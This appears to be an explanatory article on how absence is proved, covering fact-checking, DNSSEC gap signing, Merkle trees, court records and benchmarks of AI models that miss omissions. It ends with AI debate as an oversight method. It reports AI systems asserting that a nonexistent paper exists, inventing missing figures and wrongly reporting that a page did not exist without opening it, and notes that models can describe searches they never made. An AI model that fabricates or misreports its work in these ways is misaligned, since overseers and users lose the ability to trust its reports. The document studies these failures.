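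A checker who rejected every unsupported claim would have rejected 545, although the annotators had found evidence against only 98 of them and no evidence either way on the other 447. For about a fifth of the 447, they were fairly or very confident that they had missed evidence, which might have counted for or against the claim. They had reason to think so, because they had found evidence about only 757 claims with the ready-made queries and about another 244 after refining them. Evidence was especially hard to find for negated claims, such as that a drug does not treat a condition. The annotators also couldn't ask the people who had posted the claims, some of whom might have had a source.

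### A penalty for references that don't exist

A reference in a scientific paper claims that a work exists and says where to find it. An author who has read the work can confirm the reference in moments, so it makes sense to make authors responsible for checking. In May 2026 arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, set a penalty for authors who fail to check. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty, 404 Media reported. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check what a language model had written, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, it takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

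Research Information reported that arXiv's code of conduct already made every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however those contents were generated. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from them "in a number of cases", typically for three papers.

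Dietterich gave two main kinds of example, which differ in how hard they are to prove. One is a remark that the chatbot left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes. That remark is a witness that anyone who opens the paper can see. The other is a hallucinated reference. Authors are responsible for getting their references right, but before arXiv can punish them for a hallucinated one, it has to prove that no such work exists. This is easier if the reference gives a journal and page number, and an accused author can refute the charge by producing the work.

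The high threshold protects authors who cite real but obscure items, such as a local report that no catalogue lists, but it also means that arXiv will not act on many fabrications. arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and on complaints from readers, and the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* expresses doubt that the ban can be enforced. It can also be hard to decide who the claimant is. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but some submitters have added people, or entire collaborations, without telling them. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv expects the collaboration to find out who did it.

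Some publishers act when they can't verify that cited works exist. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. The publisher only had to say that it no longer had confidence in the book, without proving that the 25 works were imaginary.

### "Refuted" or "not enough evidence"

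Fact-checkers who find no support for a claim have to decide whether to call it false or unproved. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) made that choice explicit for 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators broke each claim into questions, answered them from web pages, and gave one of four verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages for the dataset's three parts.

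| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | about 2,668 | 58% |
| Supported | about 1,224 | 27% |
| Not enough evidence | about 379 | 8% |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | about 297 | 7% |

Many fact-checking organisations call a claim false when they find no evidence for it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough evidence" in such cases, whatever the organisation had decided. But annotators could choose "refuted" if the evidence, or the lack of it, left them in no real doubt. The examples in the guidelines turn on how likely a search would have been to succeed, which is the detection probability d:

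- One claim was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier one, but an earlier curfew might have left no trace online. The verdict was "not enough evidence".
- Another was that Shakira is Canadian. So much has been published about her that a Canadian connection would almost certainly have turned up, so annotators could choose "refuted".
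- A third was that India's government had announced an internet shutdown. The annotator found no announcement, but the government's usual channels didn't publish in English, so a real one could easily have escaped an English-speaking searcher. The verdict was again "not enough evidence".

If nobody has traced a suspect quotation to another speaker, the annotator should record that a search found neither the quotation nor a paraphrase of it, but did find other remarks by the same person, if possible on the same topic. Those remarks show that the search could have found the quotation if the person had said it.

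The seven-to-one ratio of "refuted" to "not enough evidence" doesn't mean that seven in eight unsupported falsehoods are contradicted by a known fact. Some of the "refuted" verdicts, like the one on Shakira, rest on a failed search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also discarded claims on which annotators still disagreed after a second round, and annotators were likely to disagree on claims at the border between these two verdicts. The annotators could also read the original fact-check and follow its links, so a professional had already done much of the searching. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims, an automated system's own queries had brought up useful evidence for 9, while the annotators' questions would have brought it up for 16.

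Glockner and colleagues focus on that reliance on earlier fact-checks in their argument about automated systems. The systems they surveyed use the text of a claim to search for trusted documents that contradict it. There may be no such document for a new falsehood, as with the sharks and the vaccine. Human fact-checkers can then trace the claim to its source, but a system that works only from the wording often can't. One false claim described a protest in Holland as being against Covid-19 measures, when the people were protesting against gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if both are about the same event, and the texts alone can't show that they are. The system would already need evidence that the claim was false to match it with the right report.

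The problem had not shown up in test results because the test data contained the answers. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims with search results. For about 70% of the claims, an automatic filter found search results that came from a fact-checking article or discussed whether the claim was true. They then checked 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found such results for 32 of them. Of the other 68, only 5 had a search result that refuted any part of the claim.

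They also trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the claims and search results. It got 59% right when there was leaked evidence and 26% when there wasn't. The gap also appeared when they tested the same claims with and without the leaks. All this applies to systems that are given only a claim's text. A system that could trace a claim to the post or document it came from could use that source to check it, as a human fact-checker can.

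Sometimes an annotator can replace an open-ended search with a single lookup. One false claim was that the Reserve Bank of India had banned 2,000-rupee notes and introduced 1,000-rupee ones. The annotator first established that the bank posts all its official announcements on its website, then looked there for this one. Once the annotator accepted the website as complete, not finding the announcement was enough to refute the claim.

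### Finding the gap in a sorted list

A complete record is more useful if it is sorted. A checker who wants to know whether "Harwick" is on an alphabetical list of one million surnames can compare it with the name in the middle, discard the half where it can't be, and repeat with the other half. Each comparison halves the list, and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so 20 comparisons are enough. The search ends either at "Harwick" or at two neighbouring names, such as "Harvey" and "Harwood", that would have "Harwick" between them if it were on the list.

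Those two neighbours are a certificate of absence. If someone else has found the gap, the checker only has to look at entries 402,117 and 402,118 and see that "Harwick" would come between them. That takes two lookups, compared with one to confirm that a name is on the list. If the list were unsorted, confirming absence would take a million.

Somebody has to sort the list first. That takes roughly 20 million comparisons, about as many as 20 complete searches of the unsorted list, so sorting saves work overall for anyone who expects to ask more than a couple of dozen questions. The order also has to match the question. An alphabetical list of surnames doesn't help you find out whether anyone on it was born in 1920, and an index of exact sentences won't reveal a paraphrase.

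### Signed gaps in the domain name system

The internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses of computers, uses gaps in a sorted list to prove that a name doesn't exist. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that nobody can forge an answer in transit. A domain's owner can easily sign an address, but can't sign a denial in advance for every name that doesn't exist, because there are too many. Signing denials on demand would mean keeping the secret signing key on every server that answers queries, including servers that other companies run.

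The solution, which became standard in 2005, is to sign the gaps. Suppose that a domain contains only example.com itself and the names api, mail and www under it. If someone asks for shop.example.com, the proof works like this:

1. Before anyone asks, the owner sorts the names and creates an NSEC ("next secure") record for each, giving the name that follows it. The last record points back to the first. The owner signs them all.
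2. The server answers the question with the signed record for mail.example.com, which gives www.example.com as the next name.
3. The resolver, the program that looks up names for the user, checks the signature with the domain's public key. The operator of .com vouches for that key, and the operator of the root of the DNS vouches for the key of .com.
4. The resolver confirms that "shop" falls between "mail" and "www".
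5. The resolver also needs a signed gap that covers *.example.com. That is a wildcard, an entry that would answer for any name not on the list.

A dishonest server can't use signed gaps to deny that mail.example.com exists, because the owner never signed a gap that spans it. The records also list what kinds of data each name has, so a server can prove that a name exists but has no address of a certain type.

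Each denial reveals two real names, so anyone can copy the whole list by asking for a name just after "api", then one just after "mail", and so on. Some owners regard their lists as confidential. NSEC3, from 2008, replaces each name with its hash, a fixed-length string that looks random and that nobody can practically turn back into the name. The owner sorts the hashes and signs the gaps between them. The resolver hashes "shop.example.com" and checks that the result falls in a signed gap. It usually needs proof that the nearest existing parent, here example.com, is on the list, and that neither the requested name nor a wildcard under that parent is.

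Hashing the names hides less than it seems to, because an attacker can collect the hashes, run millions of likely names through the same function on their own computer, and see which ones match. Sharon Goldberg and colleagues proved in 2015 that a system's servers must do public-key cryptography on demand if the system is to both resist forged answers and keep its names from being listed this way. So an owner who prepares proofs of absence in advance for this kind of record gives up some privacy.

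The proofs have two further limits. A signed gap stays valid until its signature expires, often days or weeks later, and an attacker could replay it to make a name added since then appear not to exist. NSEC3 also lets the operator of a large domain such as .com leave out subdomains that don't use DNSSEC. A gap marked "opt-out" shows only that it contains no signed subdomains, so a resolver that ignored the mark could wrongly conclude that an unsigned subdomain doesn't exist.

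### Proving absence from a Merkle tree

DNSSEC needs a signature for every gap. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets an operator commit to a whole list with a single short string. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. A list of 1,048,576 entries takes 20 rounds of pairing, and the root is typically 32 bytes long. Changing any entry changes the root, unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to do that for the hash functions in use.

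To prove that an entry is on the list, the operator sends it along with the 20 hashes that it meets on the way up. The checker recomputes the root and compares. If the list is sorted, the operator can also prove that an entry is missing:

1. The operator sends the two entries on either side of the missing one, each with its 20 hashes.
2. The checker recomputes the root from each of them and confirms that both results match the published root.
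3. The checker works out the two positions from the left and right turns on the way up, and confirms that they are consecutive.
4. The checker confirms that the missing entry would sort between the two.

The 40 hashes take up 1,280 bytes, and the checker needs no other part of the list.

The Merkle root of a sorted list doesn't show that the operator sorted it honestly. An operator who put "Harwick" among the names beginning with M could prove to one person that it is on the list. The operator could then convince another person that it isn't, by showing that "Harvey" and "Harwood" are next to each other. To prevent this, somebody has to check the order of the whole list once. A sparse Merkle tree avoids the problem by giving every possible entry a fixed place determined by its hash. Nearly all of the 2^256 places are empty, and proving that an entry is missing means proving that its place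 is empty. The checker can compute the hashes of empty branches without help, so for a million entries the operator still needs to send only about 20 hashes.

A tree without such an order gives short proofs only of presence. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, adds certificates in order of arrival. A log can prove with a few dozen hashes that it contains a particular certificate. But to check that nobody has obtained a false certificate in a website's name, its owner must read every new entry or rely on a monitoring service that does.

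### Who vouches for the list

All of these proofs show only whether an entry is on a list. That is enough for domain names, because the owner's list decides which names exist, and a name left off it doesn't work. Most records instead describe things that exist whether or not anyone writes them down. If a drug company publishes the root of a sorted tree of reported side effects, it can prove that liver failure isn't among the entries, but not that no doctor ever reported it, because an employee may have left the report out before anyone computed the root. The cryptography stops the company from changing its list later or giving different answers about the same list, though the company could still show different roots to different people unless they compare them. Someone with access to the incoming reports still has to vouch that the original list was complete.

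US courts make a similar distinction. Rule 803(10) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows testimony, or a signed certificate, that a diligent search failed to find a public record. It is an exception to the rule against hearsay, which normally bars the use of out-of-court statements as proof. A party can use this evidence to prove that the record doesn't exist, but can use it to prove that something never happened only if a public office regularly kept records of such things. For example, if an immigration office files every application for permission to return to the country, a certificate that it has none from a particular person is good evidence that the person never applied. It is much weaker evidence that they never returned, since people who cross a border illegally don't file applications.

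The search must also be diligent. In United States v. Yakobov (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a certificate that a man had no licence to deal in firearms, because the agency had searched under misspellings of his name. The register may have been complete, but the search had little chance of finding his entry. In criminal cases, a prosecutor who wants to use a certificate must give notice at least 14 days before the trial. If the defendant objects, the prosecutor must call a witness, whom the defence can question about where and how they looked.

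### What a DOI lookup proves

When someone checks a scientific reference, much depends on which list they consult. Many articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a string that the publisher registers so that entering it at doi.org leads to the article. Like a domain name, a DOI exists only if it is registered. If a string still fails to resolve after the checker has ruled out a technical fault or a delay in registration, there is no such DOI. This doesn't settle whether the paper exists, which is what the checker wants to know.

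| Result of the lookup | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The DOI leads to a work with the same title and authors | The work is registered | Whether it supports the sentence that cites it |
| The DOI leads to a different work | The reference is wrong as written | Whether the author invented it or copied the wrong DOI |
| The DOI doesn't resolve | Nobody has registered that string | Whether the work exists with another DOI, or with none |
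| The reference has no DOI | Nothing | Whether the work exists at all |

Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a service that looks up identifiers and compares the details. The service matched 93, 14 of them with small errors such as the wrong year, and flagged the other 7 as suspicious. All 7 were real. Some had no DOI, so the service could match them only by title, and others had appeared under different titles in different versions. One was listed as "Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen".

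The sample is small, but false alarms at a similar rate would far outnumber the fabrications caught. Tay cites a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who tried to verify 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as fabricated, about one in 24,000. At that rate, a checker that flagged 7% of real references would raise nearly 1,700 false alarms for every fabrication it caught. Fabrications are becoming more common, and some fields may have far more of them, but a flag alone still falls far short of the "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires.

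Some indexes also list works that don't exist. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing articles were dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so the error may have begun with careless copying. When Tay asked for the paper, the output from the free version of ChatGPT stated that it existed and linked to a journal page that only cited it. An index that includes everything anyone has cited can't show that a cited work is real. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to list only references that they can match to a work they hold, though loose matching can still credit a made-up reference to a real paper with a similar title.

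Academic search tools prevent most fabricated citations by checking them against a small set of retrieved papers. The tool retrieves real papers and gives each a tag, and the language model may cite only by tag. An ordinary program then compares every tag in the answer with the retrieved set and sends the answer back if one doesn't match. The program doesn't have to determine whether a paper exists anywhere in the world, because it has the complete set to check against. Tay warns that the method fails if fake papers get into the index from which the tool retrieves.

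None of these checks shows that a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. The claim that the paper contains a supporting passage is a separate existence claim. If the author gives the passage's page number, the checker only has to read that page. Most scientific references give no page number for the passage, so a checker who suspects that it doesn't exist has to read the whole paper to be sure.

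## How AI models handle missing evidence

AI models now do much of the first checking of documents, citations and other models' work, but in published tests they, too, often handle absence less well than presence. They miss deletions more than additions, and they answer "no" from records that cover only part of the question. Many of these tests used small or older models, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

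Missing evidence is also much more common in AI-written text than contradiction. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used another model to check claims from them. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, its articles supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did neither for 30.5%. Checkers who objected only to contradictions would let through about 25 unsupported claims for every contradicted claim they caught. Many of the unsupported claims may be true, because a Wikipedia article is not a complete record of its subject.

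### Naming the missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed. The models had to list exactly the removed lines. The 4,302 test items were poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code).

The F1 score combines the share of the missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are missing. A model that copied the whole original would list every missing line but score badly. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the best model and for three others that Fu and colleagues studied further.

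| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The last three models did far better at finding added lines. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests, the models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. On average, the models scored 56.9% lower on omissions than on insertions (percentage points, judging by the separate scores). But the comparison exaggerates the difference between presence and absence. A line about Hogwarts stands out in code even to someone who hasn't seen the original, while finding a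 missing line requires comparing the two versions.

Letting models reason at length before answering raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by an average of only 7.9%, or about 5 points. The reasoning took roughly 8,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) per item, nearly three times the length of the average document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the original document again to find the gaps.

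Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention, the mechanism that transformers use to find relevant text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model computes a "key" for each piece of text it processes, then finds relevant text by matching against those keys. A removed line leaves no key in the edited copy, so there is nothing to match. To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Scores rose by an average of 41.9%, or about 18 points, compared with the unmarked version.

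That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The markers also showed where the gaps were and how many lines to list, which would help a human reader just as much. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 52.1% even with every gap marked, so it had other difficulties.

These scores describe models from the first half of 2025. The benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place in a copy from June 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't show how 2026 models would do. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve the task by comparing the files line by line. A model that can run code therefore doesn't need to compare them by reading.

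### Turning an omission into a list of lookups

AI "scribes" now draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. A program that only matches words can't check these notes against the conversation, because the notes are supposed to use different words. A second model, called a judge, often checks them instead. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. The flawed note in each pair either lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one.

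Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI judge and counted how often each scored a flawed note lower than the correct version. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The judges did it 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. Doctors may not have the same weakness, since the paper cites an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

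Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and optimising the prompt automatically mostly made the judges either more or less suspicious of every note. It helped to have a model list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The checker can then search for a specific item, such as a mention of the patient's allergy to penicillin, whereas asking it if anything is missing gives it nothing in particular to look for. The list also defines what the check covers, though a fact left off the list will go unchecked.

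Detection was still poor. The more sensitive of two methods that worked this way flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. If half of all notes omit something, 86% of the notes it flags have an omission, but so do 40% of the notes it doesn't flag. The same reasoning applies to an AI critic that looks for flaws and reports none.

Repetition in the notes also makes omissions harder to detect. A clinical note may record a finding under "examination" and mention it again in the diagnosis. If the scribe leaves it out of the examination section, a check for the fact still finds it in the diagnosis and passes the note. Neither method dealt with such cases.

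### When nothing found means "no"

A model can correctly detect that an item is missing from the text it was given and still draw the wrong conclusion from that. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a test of that inference alone. One question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". The model receives three titles, none containing the phrase. If the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, the answer is "no", but if they come from the "highlights digest", the answer is "unknown".

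The answer "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete within its scope and that scope includes everything the question covers. For example, a complete index of a conference's main track is not enough if the question is about the whole conference.

A model can wrongly answer "no" when the evidence is partial or covers too narrow a scope (over-closure), or wrongly answer "unknown" when the evidence is complete and covers the question (under-closure). The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in the description of what the evidence covers.

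Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with seven kinds of prompt. The table shows five of them. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no" (over-closure), and the second is the percentage of "no" cases in which it answered "unknown" (under-closure).

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
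| No rule given | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |

When given no rule, all three models made more over-closure mistakes than under-closure mistakes. Half of the examples called for "no", and about 32% of the "no" answers from Qwen and Haiku were unjustified, as were 43% of those from Gemma. An unjustified "no" may still be true, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

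Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy for every model. Other changes mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When Min and colleagues told Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its over-closure halved but its under-closure more than doubled. Having the models review their answers pushed Qwen further toward "unknown" but made Gemma answer "no" more often.

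The models had the most trouble when they had to infer from the type of source that the evidence was partial. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they answered both halves of a pair correctly at least 94.9% of the time if the text stated whether the list was complete. If they had to infer this from a phrase such as "master index" or "highlights digest", they got both right in 6–15% of pairs. Across four of the seven prompts, they were right on 82–100% of the implicitly complete lists and 0–28% of the implicitly partial ones. The second look raised Qwen's score on the partial lists to 57.7% but lowered its score on the complete ones to 53.8%.

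Min and colleagues built the correct answers into the test and didn't ask people to take it. The models got the "highlights digest" half wrong, though such a digest is plainly a selection. The "master index" half is less clear, since some readers might hesitate to treat three titles from an index as everything the conference published. When the researchers made the models write down what the question asked about and what the evidence covered, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence.

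The pattern also appeared with real conference proceedings. When Haiku was given the rule and asked to reason, it was right every time it had complete title indexes for both collections in the question, 98.1% of the time when it had the complete index for only one, and 27.8% of the time when it had a selection of titles from both. Gemma's accuracy in the same three conditions was 100%, 93.6% and 3.4%. Qwen did better on the selections, at 66.5%, but when it was given the rule but not asked to reason, it answered "unknown" to every question for which the evidence was complete.

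Min and colleagues tested only small models, so their results don't show how often a frontier model makes these mistakes. The results are still a reason to test whatever model is doing the checking.

### Searching for something that isn't there

The models in CROWN-QA had to work with the evidence they were given. A model that can search the web could look for more, but it has to decide when to stop. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search on OverSearchQA, a set of questions, half of which had no proper answer. On those, a model was correct if it abstained, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking what the user meant.

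With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 24.0% that was widespread across the models. Correct abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative loss of 12.8%. Much of that loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly.

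Xie and colleagues also measured the weighted token count per correct response. They counted every token the model wrote, a quarter of every token it read, and 500 for every search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. A model that writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice has a total of 1,800 for that question. Search doubled the average count per correct response, from 382 to 765. The count was about 38,900 for a "deep research" system, which searches repeatedly before writing a report. Most models had their highest totals when they wrongly tried to answer an unanswerable question.

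But an unanswerable question differs from an absent item. If a sentence is missing from 10,000 documents, a complete search justifies a definite "no". No search can find the winner of the 2030 World Cup, one of the OverSearchQA examples, because the tournament hasn't taken place. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, one for the country and one for the US state, so the model should ask which is meant. "How many eggs do tigers lay?" comes closest to an absence, but a model that knows tigers are mammals can reject it without searching. A model that fails to abstain on such questions accepts a false or unclear premise, which is a different error from over-closure, where it denies something without enough evidence.

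Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on things that don't exist. They invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Their evidence of absence was therefore itself a search that found nothing, and a later web search on a sample suggested that 4.6% of the items did exist. Removing those didn't change the findings.

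The models were much more likely to accept an invented term when the question assumed it was real. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6.3% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, and 41.6% of the time when asked what the term meant. For its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 6.8% and 37.0%. A user who suspects a term is invented would therefore do better to ask first whether it exists.

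Abstaining too readily is also a fault. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts also correlated with abstention on rare but real ones (0.78). A model that relies on memory may have no good way to tell an obscure concept from an invented one, so its "I'm not familiar with that" is weak evidence that the concept doesn't exist.

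Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained on the invented items, probably because the search found no matches. The finding that search makes models abstain less involved a different kind of question, which produces different search results. A search for "entermolecule chemistry" should find nothing relevant, whereas a search about tigers' eggs brings up plenty of pages about tigers. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents they retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but on only 16–20% when all of them seemed to support an answer.

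The evidence for the harm is stronger, because Xie and colleagues measured it, while Jung and Gonen give no figures for the benefit. Xie and colleagues only partly tested the explanation from search results. For each question, they added ten documents indicating that it had no answer, but average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked those documents highly.

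A harder test suggests that search alone doesn't make models good at recognising fabrications. In *From Intent to Evidence*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on research tasks, including some that asked about things that don't exist, such as a Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. The best score on those tasks was 46.9%, shared by Grok's deep research system and a version of Qwen3 that reasoned without searching. Qwen3 with search scored 26.5%, though the two versions may have differed in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro's deep research system scored 5.0%.

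All 16 systems scored zero on one task, which was to extract the same figure from several companies' reports, some of which didn't contain it. Liu and colleagues suggest that having most of a table's cells filled makes a model more likely to invent the rest. But scoring was all-or-nothing, so a system could also have failed by getting one of the real figures wrong.

### What a log of searches proves

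A model's written answer may not show whether it searched properly. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a test that scores an AI agent partly on its recorded actions. Some questions ask whether an expected event took place, such as whether anybody wrote a report after a customer complaint. For each question, the test's configuration lists the places where evidence of the event should be. The answer counts for 30% of the score, and the agent's path to it, including whether it searched those places, counts for 70%. An agent that correctly guesses "no" without looking therefore scores poorly.

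In one example, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether an employee called Jamie had been involved in creating a page on the company's internal site on a certain date. The agent answered that no such page existed. The page did exist and was one of eleven items the agent should have checked, but the log showed the agent never opened it. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its path, or 0.191 overall. Flynt also gave the question and the response to two AI judges, which scored the response 0.9 and 0.85. One judge credited the agent with checking all the site's activity that day.

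The example shows that judges can approve a search that missed the decisive page if the account of it is persuasive. It doesn't show that a fixed scoring program is better than an AI judge with the same information, because the judges never saw the log. Across the 39 questions of this type, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 with search tools and 0.487, close to chance, without them. With one model and so few questions, that gap could easily be luck, but the tools evidently didn't make the agent's answers reliable.

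A log is useful because it can be a complete record of a limited set of events. If the software logs every document the agent opens, a missing entry proves that the agent didn't open that document. The software has to keep the log because a model can describe searches it never made. Flynt notes that the log doesn't include evidence that reached the agent another way, such as text already in its prompt.

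Even a perfect log proves only where the agent looked and what came back. The agent may not have searched the folder that matters, or it may have failed to recognise the item, for example because the item was a paraphrase of the sentence it searched for.

When an AI reports that it found nothing, it is safest to treat the answer as "unknown" until there is evidence of what it searched and how well. The user should ask for the search log, compare it with the scope of the question, and check whether each source was complete or only a selection. To estimate the detection probability, d, the user can hide some similar items in the same documents and see how many the AI finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, d is roughly 0.9, and the formula for failed searches gives the chance that the item exists. Whether that chance is low enough to answer "no" depends on how serious a mistake would be.

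## How debate and critique turn a search into a challenge

Suppose again that an AI system, Alice, has read all 10,000 documents and claims that none of them contains the sentence. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. Alice's opponent, Bob, has also read the documents and earns a reward for proving her wrong. If Bob names document 6,212, the judge opens it and looks for the sentence. If Bob doesn't name a document, the judge accepts Alice's claim.

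If Alice instead claims that the sentence exists, she has to name the document herself. Either way, the judge checks at most one witness. Somebody still has to read all 10,000 documents, but Bob does it instead of the judge.

Three conditions have to hold for this to work:

1. Bob can find a counterexample if there is one.
2. Bob gains by producing it.
3. The judge can check it.

If Bob names a document and the judge finds the sentence there, Alice's claim is false, even if Bob is careless or dishonest. The judge has to trust Bob only when he names nothing, because the judge is then relying on Bob's failed search as evidence that the sentence doesn't exist. Suppose Bob finds an existing match 95% of the time, reports 95% of the matches he finds, and the judge recognises 95% of the matches he reports. The detection probability d is then 0.95³, or about 0.86. If the sentence had a 50% chance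 of existing before the debate, it still has a 12% chance of existing when the debate ends without a proven match.

### What alternating moves add

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to win such debates and used complexity theory to work out how much a judge could learn from them. In their model, the judge is a fast algorithm H and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

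With a single adviser, who makes one statement x about a question q, the judge can confirm a "yes" whenever

∃x: H(q, x).

The adviser supplies a witness and the judge checks it, so the judge can handle the questions in NP. If Bob may answer with a statement y, the condition for Alice to win becomes

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y).

In words, Alice can say something that no reply defeats. The "for all" part is an absence claim, which the judge checks by looking only at the reply Bob chose instead of going through every possible reply. If Bob plays perfectly and that reply fails, no reply would have succeeded.

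In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob names Bali. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no answer that would change the judge's mind. Nobody has to list every destination or every advantage of each.

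Each further move adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge with perfect debaters can answer any question in PSPACE, because every such question can be rewritten as an alternation of this kind. PSPACE includes both NP and coNP, so the judge can confirm absence as well as existence.

A single adviser can also prove claims beyond NP if the judge asks random questions, as in the sum-check protocol. Adi Shamir showed soon after its invention that one adviser can use it to convince a judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the method doesn't work for a pile of unread documents, and few human judges could follow the algebra.

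Debate can also settle exact counts, which combine existence and absence, since "exactly six" means that there are six and that there is no seventh. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13):

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says four from 0 to 7, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is wrong. Bob challenges the second half.
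2. She divides the three into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the range from 8 to 11.
3. She divides the two into one from 8 to 9 and one from 10 to 11. Bob challenges the range from 8 to 9.
4. She now has to say which of the two is prime, and says 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

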